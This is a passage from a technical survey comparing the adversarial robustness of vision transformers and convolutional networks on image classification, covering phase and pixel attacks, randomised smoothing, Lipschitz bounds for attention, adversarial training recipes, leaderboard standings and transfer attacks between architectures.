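where MSE is the mean squared change to the image values. A higher PSNR means a fainter change. Changing every value by 0.001 gives 60 decibels (dB), and changing every value by 4/255 gives about 36 dB. PSNR is a crude guide to what people notice, but three other quality measures produced similar trends.

They also examined a wide range of attack strengths, because the ranking can change with strength. Under FGSM, for example, DeiT-S was more robust than both ResNets above 40 dB but about as vulnerable as they were at 30 to 35 dB.

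The transformers were more vulnerable than the ResNets to strong magnitude and phase attacks. This disadvantage disappeared for the ViTs and DeiT-S above about 45 to 50 dB, where the average change is around one grey level or less. Their advantage under pixel attacks was clearest in this range. The results therefore support Shao and colleagues' conclusion for tiny pixel changes, but not for larger magnitude or phase changes.

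The most effective attack also differed by network. The pixel attack worked best against both ResNets, and the phase attack worked best against the ViTs and Swin-B. DeiT-S, like a CNN, was more vulnerable to the pixel attack. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its training, in which it learned partly by imitating a CNN. A DeiT-S trained without this imitation was more vulnerable to the phase attack.

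The pixel attack did worse than the phase attack on ViTs at the same PSNR, although it can change every value freely and so could produce any image that the phase attack produces. Its weaker results must therefore come from a search that failed to find the best image, and at these strengths it made the ViTs look more robust than they were. The settings may have contributed, since Kim and colleagues used the same step size for all three kinds of change and stopped a search after five steps without improvement. An attack on magnitude and phase together also did worse on transformers than attacks on only one of them, despite having more freedom, and they attribute this to the harder optimisation.

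They also suggest why the search works poorly. They moved gradually from a clean image to an attacked one and measured how sharply the direction of the network's features changed. For ViT-B and Swin-B, the direction changed sharply on the way to a pixel-attacked image but only slightly on the way to a phase-attacked one. A gradient is a poor guide for the search when the direction keeps changing. This fits the results for transformers, but they didn't measure a ResNet, so the measurement can't explain the difference between the architectures.

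There is better evidence that ViTs depend on phase. Kim and colleagues combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B predicted the class of the image that supplied the phases in 33.9% of cases, compared with 2.0% for ResNet50. Both networks almost never predicted the class of the image that supplied the magnitudes. In another test, ViT-B was still 85.6% accurate when every magnitude was reduced by 90%, but this is weak evidence about its dependence on magnitudes, because reducing them all equally only makes the image darker.

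### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

All the results so far depend on an attacker's search. Randomised smoothing avoids this by building a new classifier from an existing one and proving that no sufficiently small perturbation can change its answer. Unlike the certified patch defence, which hides most of the image, it adds random noise everywhere:

1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value.
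2. Classify each noisy copy.
3. Choose the class that wins the most votes.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The answer can't change for any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. A perturbation of length *r* shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by *r*. On the normal scale, this can lower the winner by at most *r*/σ and raise the runner-up by at most *r*/σ, so the two can't meet until *r* reaches *R*.

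With σ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, and *R* is about 0.32. For a radius of 0.5, the winner needs about 97.7% of the votes if the runner-up gets the rest. The network estimates these probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, that greater confidence requires more computation.

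Noise with σ = 0.25 has a standard deviation of about 64 grey levels, which makes an ordinary classifier very inaccurate. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to denoise the copies before each classifier received them. The table gives the classifiers' certified accuracy.

| Network | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S/16 | 63.5% | 44.8% | 26.0% |
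| ViT-S/16 | 59.4% | 39.7% | 20.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 51.6% | 34.8% | 18.8% |
| ResNet50 | 45.8% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 40.4% | 30.4% | 18.2% |
| VGG16 | 37.7% | 19.6% | 7.7% |

The plain ViTs are again more accurate, but most of their lead is present before perturbations are considered. On noisy images passed through the denoiser, ViT-S/16 had 64.8% accuracy, compared with 47.8% for both ResNet50 and ResNet18. This 17-point difference falls to 13 points at a radius of 0.5 and 8 points at 0.8. However, the ViT retains a slightly larger share of its starting accuracy at 0.5, 61% compared with 56%.

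The denoisers may also explain part of the starting difference. Without them, accuracy on noisy images was about 5% for ViT-S/16 and 6% for the ResNets, so the ViT itself was no better at handling heavy noise. Shao and colleagues found it harder to train a denoiser for the ResNet, and a better one might reduce the gap.

ViT-S/16's lead over ConvNeXt-S is less certain than its lead over ResNet50. Every certified figure for ConvNeXt-S is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests that it was tested on about 250 images. The standard error at a radius of 0.5 would then be about three points, so the five-point lead could be partly chance.

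A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values by 0.001 has a Euclidean length of 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.39, so a certificate at radius 0.4 covers every attack within the earlier budget of 0.001. At this radius, the smoothed ViT-S/16 had a certified accuracy of 44.2% and the smoothed ResNet50 had 31.4%. The ResNet's guaranteed accuracy is more than twice the 13.2% that ResNet50-32x4d had under AutoAttack without smoothing, and the ViT's lead is about 13 points, compared with 35 without smoothing. With smoothing, DeiT-S is ahead of ViT-S/16 at every radius in the table, although it was 18 points behind under AutoAttack.

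### Why attention has no global Lipschitz bound

A network's Lipschitz constant offers another kind of guarantee. A function has Lipschitz constant *L* if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than *L* times that distance. For perturbations measured by Euclidean length, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

$$C(x)=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

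where $F_y$ is the score of the winning class and the other term is the score of its best rival. With a lead of 0.7 and *L* = 1, no perturbation shorter than about 0.49 can change the answer. Unlike smoothing, this takes one pass through the network and gives a certain guarantee.

A convolution has a finite Lipschitz constant because its weights are fixed, and multiplying the constants of all layers gives a bound for the whole network. This bound is usually far too large to be useful, since fifty layers with a constant of 2 each would give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Certified networks therefore use layers designed to have a constant of at most 1 and are trained to increase the correct class's lead over the others.

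Dot-product attention, the standard form, has no finite constant over all possible inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved this in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number and the score between tokens *i* and *j* is $a x_i x_j$. If $x_i$ = 0, all its scores are zero, so it attends equally to all *N* tokens and its output is their average. A slight change to $x_i$ tilts the weights towards tokens at one end of the range. The rate at which its output changes is

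$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\text{Var}(x)+\frac{1}{N}$$

where Var(*x*) is the variance of the tokens. With *a* = 1 and tokens of 0, −10 and 10, the rate is 67. With tokens of 0, −100 and 100, it is 6,667. Spreading the tokens further raises it without limit, so no constant can cover every input.

This doesn't show that a ViT is less robust than a CNN on real images. Pixel values have a limited range, and Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih point out that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) add in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that normalisation layers keep the tokens entering attention within a range fixed by the network's parameters. A finite constant also doesn't guarantee robustness. The ordinary ResNets in Shao and colleagues' tests have one, and AutoAttack still fooled them with changes of a quarter of a grey level.

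Local bounds are more relevant because they describe how fast the output can change near a given input or within a limited set of inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that known local bounds grow with the number of tokens and their size. Castin and colleagues proved that, for tokens of limited size, the Lipschitz constant grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. They observed slower growth, close to the fourth root, in the language models BERT and GPT-2 on real text, although they could construct inputs that reached the square-root rate. They did not test images, but if images behaved like text, going from 196 tokens to the 576 of a 384×384 image would raise the constant by about 30%, rather than the 70% expected at the square-root rate.

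Yudin and colleagues showed that the local bound also depends on how a head distributes its attention. For one head, the largest factor by which a tiny change can grow is at most

$$\lVert W^V\rVert_2\Big(\lVert P\rVert_2+2\lVert X\rVert_2^2\,\lVert A\rVert_2\max_i m_i\Big)$$

Here *X* holds the tokens, *P* the attention weights, $W^V$ the value matrix and *A* the combined query and key matrices. The term $m_i$ measures how strongly token *i*'s attention weights respond to a change in their scores. It is at most $p_1(1-p_1+p_2)$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights. This bound is 0.5 when two tokens each have half the attention, about 0.06 when one of 196 tokens has 94% of it, and 0.005 when all 196 have equal weight. A head is therefore most sensitive when its attention is split between two tokens, and much less sensitive when nearly all of it is on one.

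This agrees with Lovisotto and colleagues' finding that little gradient passes through attention weights that are already concentrated. But the bound covers only tiny changes to the original image, so it does not apply to a patch large enough to move a head's attention to another token.

On 5,000 ImageNet images, the new bound was tighter than earlier ones across the heads and layers of a ViT-L. Yudin and colleagues then trained ViTs with a penalty on the sensitivity of the attention weights. On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 from 2.1% to 3.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.1% to 88.8%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the best version raised AutoAttack accuracy from 6.9% to 12.0%. Making attention less sensitive seems to help a little, but the models still misclassify most attacked images.

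The missing global bound makes certification harder in practice. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks built for certification. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) reports the best certified robustness for a transformer-based design, but its network replaces attention with a simple shifting operation. These results concern how easily a designer can bound each layer. Randomised smoothing needs no such bound, and the networks with ordinary attention had the larger guarantees under that method.

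## Which networks gain most from adversarial training

Without adversarial training, ViTs and CNNs both score at or near zero against attacks with a budget of 4/255 (four grey levels). A useful comparison at that strength therefore requires networks trained on attacked images. In 2021, such training was harder for ViTs than for CNNs because the standard way of training a ViT could fail completely once attacks were added.

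### The collapse of DeiT-S

Bai and colleagues first trained DeiT-S on adversarial images with its three usual augmentations (distortion, blending and pasting) at full strength. The trained network was about 4% accurate under five steps of PGD at 4/255. They concluded that combining all three augmentations with an attack made the training images too hard for a network that had not yet learned to recognise anything.

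To remedy this, they raised the augmentation's strength step by step over the first ten epochs, for example by moving RandAug's distortion setting from 1 to 9. Accuracy under the same attack rose to about 44%, and the resulting DeiT-S is the one that tied with a ResNet-50 using GELU.

Switching to the CNN recipe also prevented the collapse, but it lowered clean accuracy from 66.5% to 59.9%. Bai and colleagues attribute this drop to the missing augmentation and to the optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Gradients in a transformer's attention layers vary greatly in size between parameters, and SGD, unlike AdamW, does not compensate for this.

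The collapse can be avoided, however. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained DeiT-S with full augmentation from the start and reached 32.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. They suspect that warming up the learning rate over ten epochs instead of five prevented the collapse. Networks without attention can collapse too. When they trained ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, with the heavy augmentation that its designers recommend, its accuracy ended at 0.08%.

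### Pre-training and gradient clipping

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, looked for a reliable method of adversarial training on two smaller data sets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They found two steps almost essential for a plain ViT.

The first is to start from weights already trained normally on ImageNet. Starting from random weights, ViT-B failed to fit the attacked training images, reaching only about 30% robust accuracy on them. Pre-training raised robust accuracy on test images by about 16 points on average. Pre-training on the much larger ImageNet-21K gave no further benefit, so the advantage seems to come more from a good starting point than from extra data.

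The second step is gradient clipping, which shrinks any weight update whose gradient is larger than a set limit. Without it, the gradients grew out of control at the start of training, and both ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes. Clipping raised ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.2% on Imagenette. Swin-B, which computes attention within small windows, trained successfully without clipping and gained at most one percentage point from it. Clipping made almost no difference to CNNs.

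Mo and colleagues also recommend SGD over AdamW, whereas Bai and colleagues found AdamW better. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B reached 49.1% with the best SGD schedule and 46.8% with the best AdamW schedule. The findings may differ because Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S on ImageNet from random weights, while Mo and colleagues fine-tuned networks already trained to classify photographs. On Imagenette, the two optimisers were only 0.2 points apart for ViT-B. All the Imagenette figures are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test set of 500 images and a standard error of about two points, so this gap is too small to favour either optimiser.

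They then added two ways of weakening the attack early in training. Each transformer block adds the output of its attention layer to its unchanged input, so the attack's gradient can flow back by two routes. Attention Random Dropping randomly removes the route through attention, with a probability that falls from 1 to 0 over the first epochs. Perturbation Random Masking leaves randomly chosen patches unperturbed, and their share falls in the same way.

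For most networks, the two methods together added between 0.6 and 2.4 points on CIFAR-10. Mo and colleagues chose the warm-up length separately for each network and method, which favours the new methods when differences are this small. ConViT-S, a transformer whose attention starts out behaving like convolution, gained much more, rising from 30.6% to 48.9%, because the ordinary procedure had largely failed on it. Like the gradual augmentation of Bai and colleagues, these methods seem to work mainly by making the first epochs easier.

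The comparison with CNNs came out differently on each data set:

| Data set and budget | CNN | Robust accuracy | Transformer | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-50 | 49.0% | Swin-Ti | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide ResNet-50-2 | 51.3% | Swin-S | 44.9% |
| Imagenette, 8/255 | ResNet-50 | 61.0% | Swin-Ti | 71.8% |
| Imagenette, 8/255 | Wide ResNet-50-2 | 62.0% | Swin-S | 73.8% |
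| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wide ResNet-50-2 | 38.1% | Swin-B | 38.6% |

Mo and colleagues suggest that Swin's design, which handles objects at several scales, doesn't help on CIFAR-10 because the images are only 32×32 pixels. The ten-point lead on Imagenette is well beyond sampling error, but it shrinks to half a point on the full ImageNet, where Swin-B is also the larger network.

### Lighter augmentation

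Debenedetti and colleagues solved the training problem by removing the strong augmentation permanently. They worked mostly with XCiT, a hybrid whose attention layers relate feature channels to each other instead of tokens, and which also contains convolutions. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet they tried all sixteen combinations of four strong augmentations. The best results came from using none of them, or only one that erases random rectangles. They then trained XCiT-S12 on the full ImageNet, adding one change at a time:

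| Change to the training of XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer recipe | 71.7% | 28.7% |
| Budget rises gradually over ten epochs | 72.0% | 29.4% |
| Only cropping, flipping and colour changes | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| Weight decay raised from 0.05 to 0.5 | 72.3% | 41.8% |

Lighter augmentation contributed 9.4 of the 13.1 points gained. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial training already regularises the network strongly, because the network has to classify every image correctly throughout a small neighbourhood around it, so heavy augmentation uses up capacity without improving generalisation. Higher weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, may replace some of the regularisation from augmentation.

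With the light recipe, attacks with only a few steps were also more effective against the network throughout training, so the network learned from stronger attacks without extra computation. A smooth activation function helped the ResNet in much the same way.

The same recipe raised DeiT-S from 32.7% to 37.9%, about two points above the ResNet-50 with GELU that had previously matched it. This doesn't establish a transformer advantage, because the ResNet-50 wasn't retrained with the new recipe. ConvNeXt-T gained the most. Its training had collapsed under the earlier recipe, but it reached 44.4% with the new one. That put a CNN ahead of an XCiT of similar size, although the paper was written to show the potential of transformers.

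The largest network, XCiT-L12, with 104 million parameters, reached 47.6% when trained with a two-step attack. With a single-step attack it reached only 43.8%, less than the 45.2% of the medium-sized XCiT-M12. Testing with ten-step PGD, a weaker attack, had again given a misleading ranking, placing XCiT-L12 above XCiT-M12.

### Replacing the patch embedding with convolutions

A convolutional stem replaces a ViT's usual linear map from patches to tokens with a short stack of convolutions. In the version for ViTs, four layers each halve the width and height, so a 224×224 image shrinks to 14×14 positions. The transformer still receives 196 tokens, but neighbouring tokens now draw on overlapping regions of the image. The stem raises ViT-S from 22.1 to 22.8 million parameters.

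Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, tested this change on three designs. ViT-S uses attention and keeps the same number of tokens throughout. ConvNeXt-T uses convolution and shrinks its feature maps in stages. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has the ViT's layout but replaces attention with convolution. Singh and colleagues started each network from random weights with basic augmentation, then added ordinary pre-training on ImageNet, heavy augmentation and a longer schedule. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 images.

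| Network | Random start | Pre-trained start | Heavy augmentation | 300 epochs, not 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S with stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |

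ViT-S gained 16.3 points between its plain version with a random start and the version with every improvement, while ConvNeXt-T gained 12.4. ConvNeXt-T's lead shrank from 5.3 points to 1.4, which is only slightly larger than its sampling error.

ViT-S and isotropic ConvNeXt-S differ mainly in whether attention or convolution mixes the tokens, so comparing them isolates the effect of attention better than comparing DeiT-S with ResNet-50, which differ in many other ways. With the ordinary patch embedding, their robust accuracies stay within 0.7 points of each other at every stage. With the convolutional stem, the ViT finishes 2.2 points ahead, so attention may help a little once the early layers suit it. ConvNeXt-T's early advantage over both probably comes from its layout, which changes resolution in stages.

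Pre-training also explains why studies disagree about heavy augmentation. Heavy augmentation harmed the randomly initialised networks of Debenedetti and colleagues and made a randomly initialised ConvNeXt fail in Singh and colleagues' experiments. It added about five points to ConvNeXt-T when training started from pre-trained weights. The ViT and the isotropic ConvNeXt needed the longer training schedule as well. Mo and colleagues had found no benefit from longer training, but they used much smaller data sets.

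Singh and colleagues used two attack steps during training, while Bai and colleagues used one. To check whether the extra step explained their results, Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-T with the stem for 50 epochs using a single step. It reached 46.4%, compared with 47.5% with two steps, so the stronger training attack accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

The benefit of the stem is surprising given the earlier results on hybrids. Without adversarial training, ViTs with a convolutional first stage were easier to attack than plain ones, apparently because they relied more on fine patterns. Adversarial training penalises reliance on patterns that a small perturbation can overwrite, so the stem may keep its main advantage, making a transformer easier to train, without also making it easier to attack. No experiment here tests that explanation directly.

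### Attacks that the training did not include

All of these networks were trained against attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 4/255. Singh and colleagues also attacked them under two other limits, a Euclidean length of 2 for the whole change and a total of 75 for the absolute changes to all values. The second limit allows an attacker to change 75 values from 0 to 1, a much larger change to each value than training allowed.

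The convolutional stem helped far more against these two attacks than against the familiar one. It raised ConvNeXt-T's robustness from 38.0% to 48.4% under the Euclidean limit and from 14.9% to 24.5% under the limit on total change. ViT-S rose from 37.5% to 50.4% and from 15.1% to 26.7%. Singh and colleagues do not know why. When they replaced InternImage's original convolutional stem with a patch embedding, its robustness to the familiar attack did not change, but its robustness to the other two fell.

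At larger sizes, the ranking of the two designs depends on the attack:

| Network, with stem, 250 epochs | Each value, 4/255 | Euclidean length, 2 | Total change, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |

The ViT scores 1.5 points lower on the attack that both networks trained against, but seven and nine points higher on the other two. Attention is one possible reason for this advantage, but keeping a constant number of tokens may matter as much. Among the smaller networks with stems, the isotropic ConvNeXt, which also keeps that number constant, kept 27.9% accuracy under the limit on total change, more than either ViT-S or ConvNeXt-T. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither design is clearly better.

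### Training on a billion images

Because adversarial training takes so much computation, most researchers have kept to small networks and small, low-resolution data sets such as CIFAR-10. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation by splitting training into a long first stage with small images and weak attacks and a short second stage with full-sized images and stronger attacks.

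In tests with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, using 20 steps of PGD at 4/255, training on full-sized images throughout gave a robust accuracy of 54.5%. Shrinking the first-stage images to 112×112 pixels, which reduces the number of tokens from 196 to 49, saved about three-quarters of the computation and lowered robust accuracy by only two points, to 52.5%. Hiding a random three-quarters of the patches saved as much computation but lowered robust accuracy by eight points, presumably because more of the image is lost. The second stage was essential, as the network trained only on 112×112 images reached just 39.3%.

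Attack strength mattered mainly in the second stage. Robust accuracy was almost identical with one, two or three attack steps in the first stage (52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%), but fell to 50.6% when the second stage used one step instead of three.

To go beyond labelled images, Wang and colleagues used DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. A fixed text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the loss is low when an image's vector is close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. The attack changes the image to raise this loss, so adversarial training does not need class labels.

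The largest network was ViT-g/14, a standard ViT with about a billion parameters. During training, it processed 5.12 billion images at 84×84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224×224 and 6.4 million at 336×336. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous record. It also reached 70.4% under the Euclidean limit and 46.7% under the limit on total change, although it was trained with neither limit.

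### Standings at 4/255

The RobustBench leaderboard tests every network with AutoAttack on the same 5,000 ImageNet images. The table shows results published under that protocol up to January 2024. The record holder comes first, followed by leading networks of around 100 million parameters. Later entries may have changed the order.

| Network | Type | Parameters | Data for adversarial training | Clean | AutoAttack | Year |
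|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-g/14 | ViT | About 1 billion | DataComp-1B, ImageNet | 83.9% | 71.0% | 2024 |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | Modern CNN | 89 million | ImageNet | 75.2% | 56.3% | 2023 |
| Swin-B | Windowed transformer | 88 million | ImageNet | 76.2% | 56.2% | 2023 |
| ViT-B with stem | Hybrid | 87 million | ImageNet | 76.3% | 54.7% | 2023 |
| ViT-B | ViT | 87 million | ImageNet | 76.6% | 53.5% | 2023 |
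| XCiT-L12 | Hybrid | 104 million | ImageNet | 73.8% | 47.6% | 2022 |

Singh and colleagues list the figures for Swin-B and the plain ViT-B, which come from other groups. ConvNeXt-B scores slightly higher than in the previous comparison because it was trained here with three attack steps.

Scale separates these networks far more than architecture does. The best CNN, windowed transformer and ViT with a stem are within 1.6 points of each other at nearly equal size, while ViT-g/14 is almost 15 points ahead of all three. XCiT-L12 trails those three by much more than 1.6 points, but it was trained with an earlier recipe that used a random start and fewer epochs, so its result is weak evidence about hybrids.

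Increasing model size helps both designs about equally. With the convolutional stem and two attack steps in training, going from the small to the base version, which has roughly three to four times as many parameters, added 6.7 points for ConvNeXt and 6.6 for the ViT.

It is less clear how much of the record comes from the network rather than the data. Wang and colleagues trained the smaller ViT-H/14 on the same images, and it reached 69.8%, only 1.2 points less than ViT-g/14, so much of the improvement may come from the data. Resolution may also have contributed. Singh and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-B by 1.2 points by testing at 256×256 pixels instead of 224×224.

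The record also doesn't show how a CNN would perform with the same resources. Wang and colleagues concentrated on ViTs because they are known to scale well. The previous generation of large robust networks, at around 200 million parameters, included both Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. Without a CNN trained on a billion attacked images for comparison, ViT-g/14 shows that high robustness is possible with attention but not whether it requires attention.

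### Training results from 2025 and 2026

Generated images are another possible source of training data, though earlier attempts to use them for adversarial training on ImageNet had brought limited improvement. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, studied how the amount of synthetic data and the size of the network affect this training. They observed that the training loss began to oscillate and that this led to adversarial overfitting, in which the network becomes more robust on its training images than on new ones. They proposed training strategies to reduce the problem.

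Other work seeks robustness from the network's design alone. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*, Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) modified DeiT so that each block processes only the tokens it selects, using information gathered at several scales. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the modified network outperformed DeiT against all twelve attacks tested, by 27% on average, with no adversarial training. When it selected about half the tokens, it also used 35% fewer operations than DeiT-S and was one point more accurate on clean images.

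This result should be compared with those for undefended networks, not with the figures above. The selection step also makes a yes-or-no decision, so an ordinary gradient does not show how a small change to the image would alter it. A gradient attack could therefore miss effective perturbations, and an attack designed around the selection step would be a stronger test.

### A theorem about overfitting

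Adversarial overfitting is common in practice, and Debenedetti and colleagues guarded against it by keeping the version of each network that did best during training. Zhang and colleagues study when a transformer can avoid the problem through benign overfitting, in which a network fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. Earlier theory had established benign overfitting under adversarial training for linear models and two-layer networks, and their April 2026 paper extends the result to the one-layer attention model described earlier.

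Each of the model's two classes has its own signal vector μ, and both vectors have the same length. The noise in the remaining patches is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ per coordinate, and is orthogonal to both signals. The proof assumes the attacker finds the worst perturbation exactly.

The theorem's main conditions concern the number of training images *N*, the number of values per patch *d*, and the signal-to-noise ratio

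$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\sigma_p\sqrt d}$$

$N\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ only has to exceed some constant when the perturbation is small enough for attention to learn normally. When the perturbation is larger and the attention weights stay nearly equal, the network loses the use of attention, and $N\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ has to exceed a constant divided by ε, the target training loss (not the attack budget). For a target loss of 0.01, that means roughly a hundred times more data or a correspondingly stronger signal. Training also takes longer by a factor equal to the number of patches, though the final network can still be robust.

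The definition of SNR makes the earlier bound on the error under attack easier to read. Since $d\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ equals $\lVert\mu\rVert_2^2/\sigma_p^2$, the bound becomes

$$\exp\left(-C\,\frac{(\lVert\mu\rVert_2-\tau)^2}{\sigma_p^2}\right)$$

The attacker can shorten the signal by at most τ, and the bound depends on how large the remaining signal is relative to the noise. If the bound is 0.03% on clean images, it rises to about 13% when the attacker can cancel half of the signal.

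Real ViTs are far outside these conditions. The theorem requires *d* to grow at least as fast as *N*², times further factors that make the requirement stricter. A ViT-B patch has 768 values, so if the unstated constants and logarithmic terms are ignored, the condition already fails with 28 training images, and ImageNet has 1.3 million. The background in photographs also often shares colours and textures with the object, so assuming that noise is at right angles to the signal is a strong simplification.

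Zhang and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet agree with their predictions, which suggests that the behaviour may extend beyond the conditions under which they can prove it. But benign overfitting also occurs in models without attention, so the theorem is no reason to expect a ViT to gain more from adversarial training than a CNN.

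## Whether attacks on one architecture work on the other

An attacker who lacks a classifier's weights can still try a transfer attack, which uses perturbations made on another model. If perturbations made on CNNs seldom fooled ViTs, a ViT would be fairly safe from an attacker who had only CNNs, even if it did badly under white-box attack. But a low transfer rate may only reflect a poorly matched source model or a weak attack, in which case a better attacker would succeed more often.

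### Transfer within and between families

Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer among eight networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and seven on ImageNet. The networks were ViTs, ordinary ResNets and pre-trained Big Transfer (BiT) ResNets. For each pair, they took 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly and used FGSM, PGD and PGD with momentum to attack one network, the source. They recorded how often the other network, the target, misclassified the altered images, using whichever attack transferred best. As in their white-box tests, the attacks could change each pixel value by up to about eight grey levels on the CIFAR sets and sixteen on ImageNet. The table gives the ImageNet rates in per cent.

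| Source | To ViT-B/16 | To ViT-L/16 | To BiT-50 | To BiT-152x4 | To ResNet-50 | To ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1 | 40.8 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 40.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9 | – | 40.0 | 26.9 | 43.7 | 40.8 |
| BiT-50 | 9.8 | 8.4 | – | 24.9 | 24.7 | 18.7 |
| BiT-152x4 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 28.0 | – | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 24.4 | – | 86.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 54.1 | 26.8 | 89.4 | – |

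Perturbations made against one of the two ViTs fool the other about 90% of the time, and the same is true of the two ordinary ResNets. Perturbations from the ResNets fool the ViTs on 19% to 26% of images, and those from the BiT models do so on fewer than 10%. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that attacks generally transfer well within a family of models but poorly between families.

Differences in training, network size and image resolution can limit the transfer of attacks as much as a difference in architecture can. BiT-152x4 and ResNet-50 are both convolutional, yet perturbations from BiT-152x4 fool ResNet-50 on 15.1% of images, while those from ViT-B/16 fool it on 44.0%. Even the two BiT models rarely fool each other. Perturbations from ViT-B/16 fool a ViT-L/16 that takes 512×512 images on 39.6% of attempts, slightly less often than they fool ResNet-50.

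On CIFAR-10, transfer between ViTs and ordinary ResNets was lower still. Perturbations from ViT-L/16 fooled ResNet-56 on 13.0% of images, and those from ResNet-56 fooled ViT-L/16 on only 5.3%. Perturbations from a hybrid of a ResNet and a transformer transferred more broadly, fooling ViT-B/16 on 58.1% of images and BiT-50 on 61.0%.

### The direction of transfer

Shao and colleagues ran a similar test on ImageNet using only FGSM, with budgets of up to 0.1 (about 25 grey levels). They chose FGSM, a single-step attack, because earlier work had found that single-step attacks transfer better than multi-step ones. Perturbations made on CNNs rarely fooled the ViTs, while those made on ViTs fooled other networks more often.

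They attribute this asymmetry to the frequency of the features each attack changes. An attack on a CNN disturbs high-frequency patterns specific to that network, whereas an attack on a ViT has to change features that other networks are more likely to share. A simpler explanation is that a perturbation of a given size does more damage to an undefended CNN than to a ViT, whichever network it was designed to attack.

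The ImageNet results above show the same asymmetry, with attacks transferring from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 at a rate of 44.0% and in the other direction at 23.8%. The asymmetry reversed on CIFAR-100, where Mahmood and colleagues found that perturbations made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-56 on 9.0% of images, while those made on ResNet-56 fooled ViT-B/16 on 22.2%. Neither explanation accounts for this reversal.

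### Why reports of transfer differ

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, start from the seemingly opposite finding that perturbations from ViTs transfer poorly. Much of the disagreement comes from the groups using different comparisons. With momentum PGD at a budget of 16/255, perturbations from DeiT-B fooled ResNet-152 on 44.7% of images. Those from MNAS, a small CNN, fooled ResNet-152 on 54.3% and ViT-L on only 18.9%. ViT perturbations therefore transfer to a CNN better than CNN perturbations transfer to a ViT, but less well than CNN perturbations transfer to another CNN.

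Transfer between architectures also depends on the type of attack. When Naseer and colleagues replaced FGSM with ten steps of PGD at the same budget, the success rate of attacks made on DeiT-B fell from 31.6% to 25.6% against ResNet-152 but rose from 50.2% to 69.8% against ViT-S, a close relative of DeiT-B. Extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to the source model, which seems to improve transfer to similar networks and reduce it to different ones. A study that uses plain PGD will therefore find a larger gap between architectures than one that uses FGSM.

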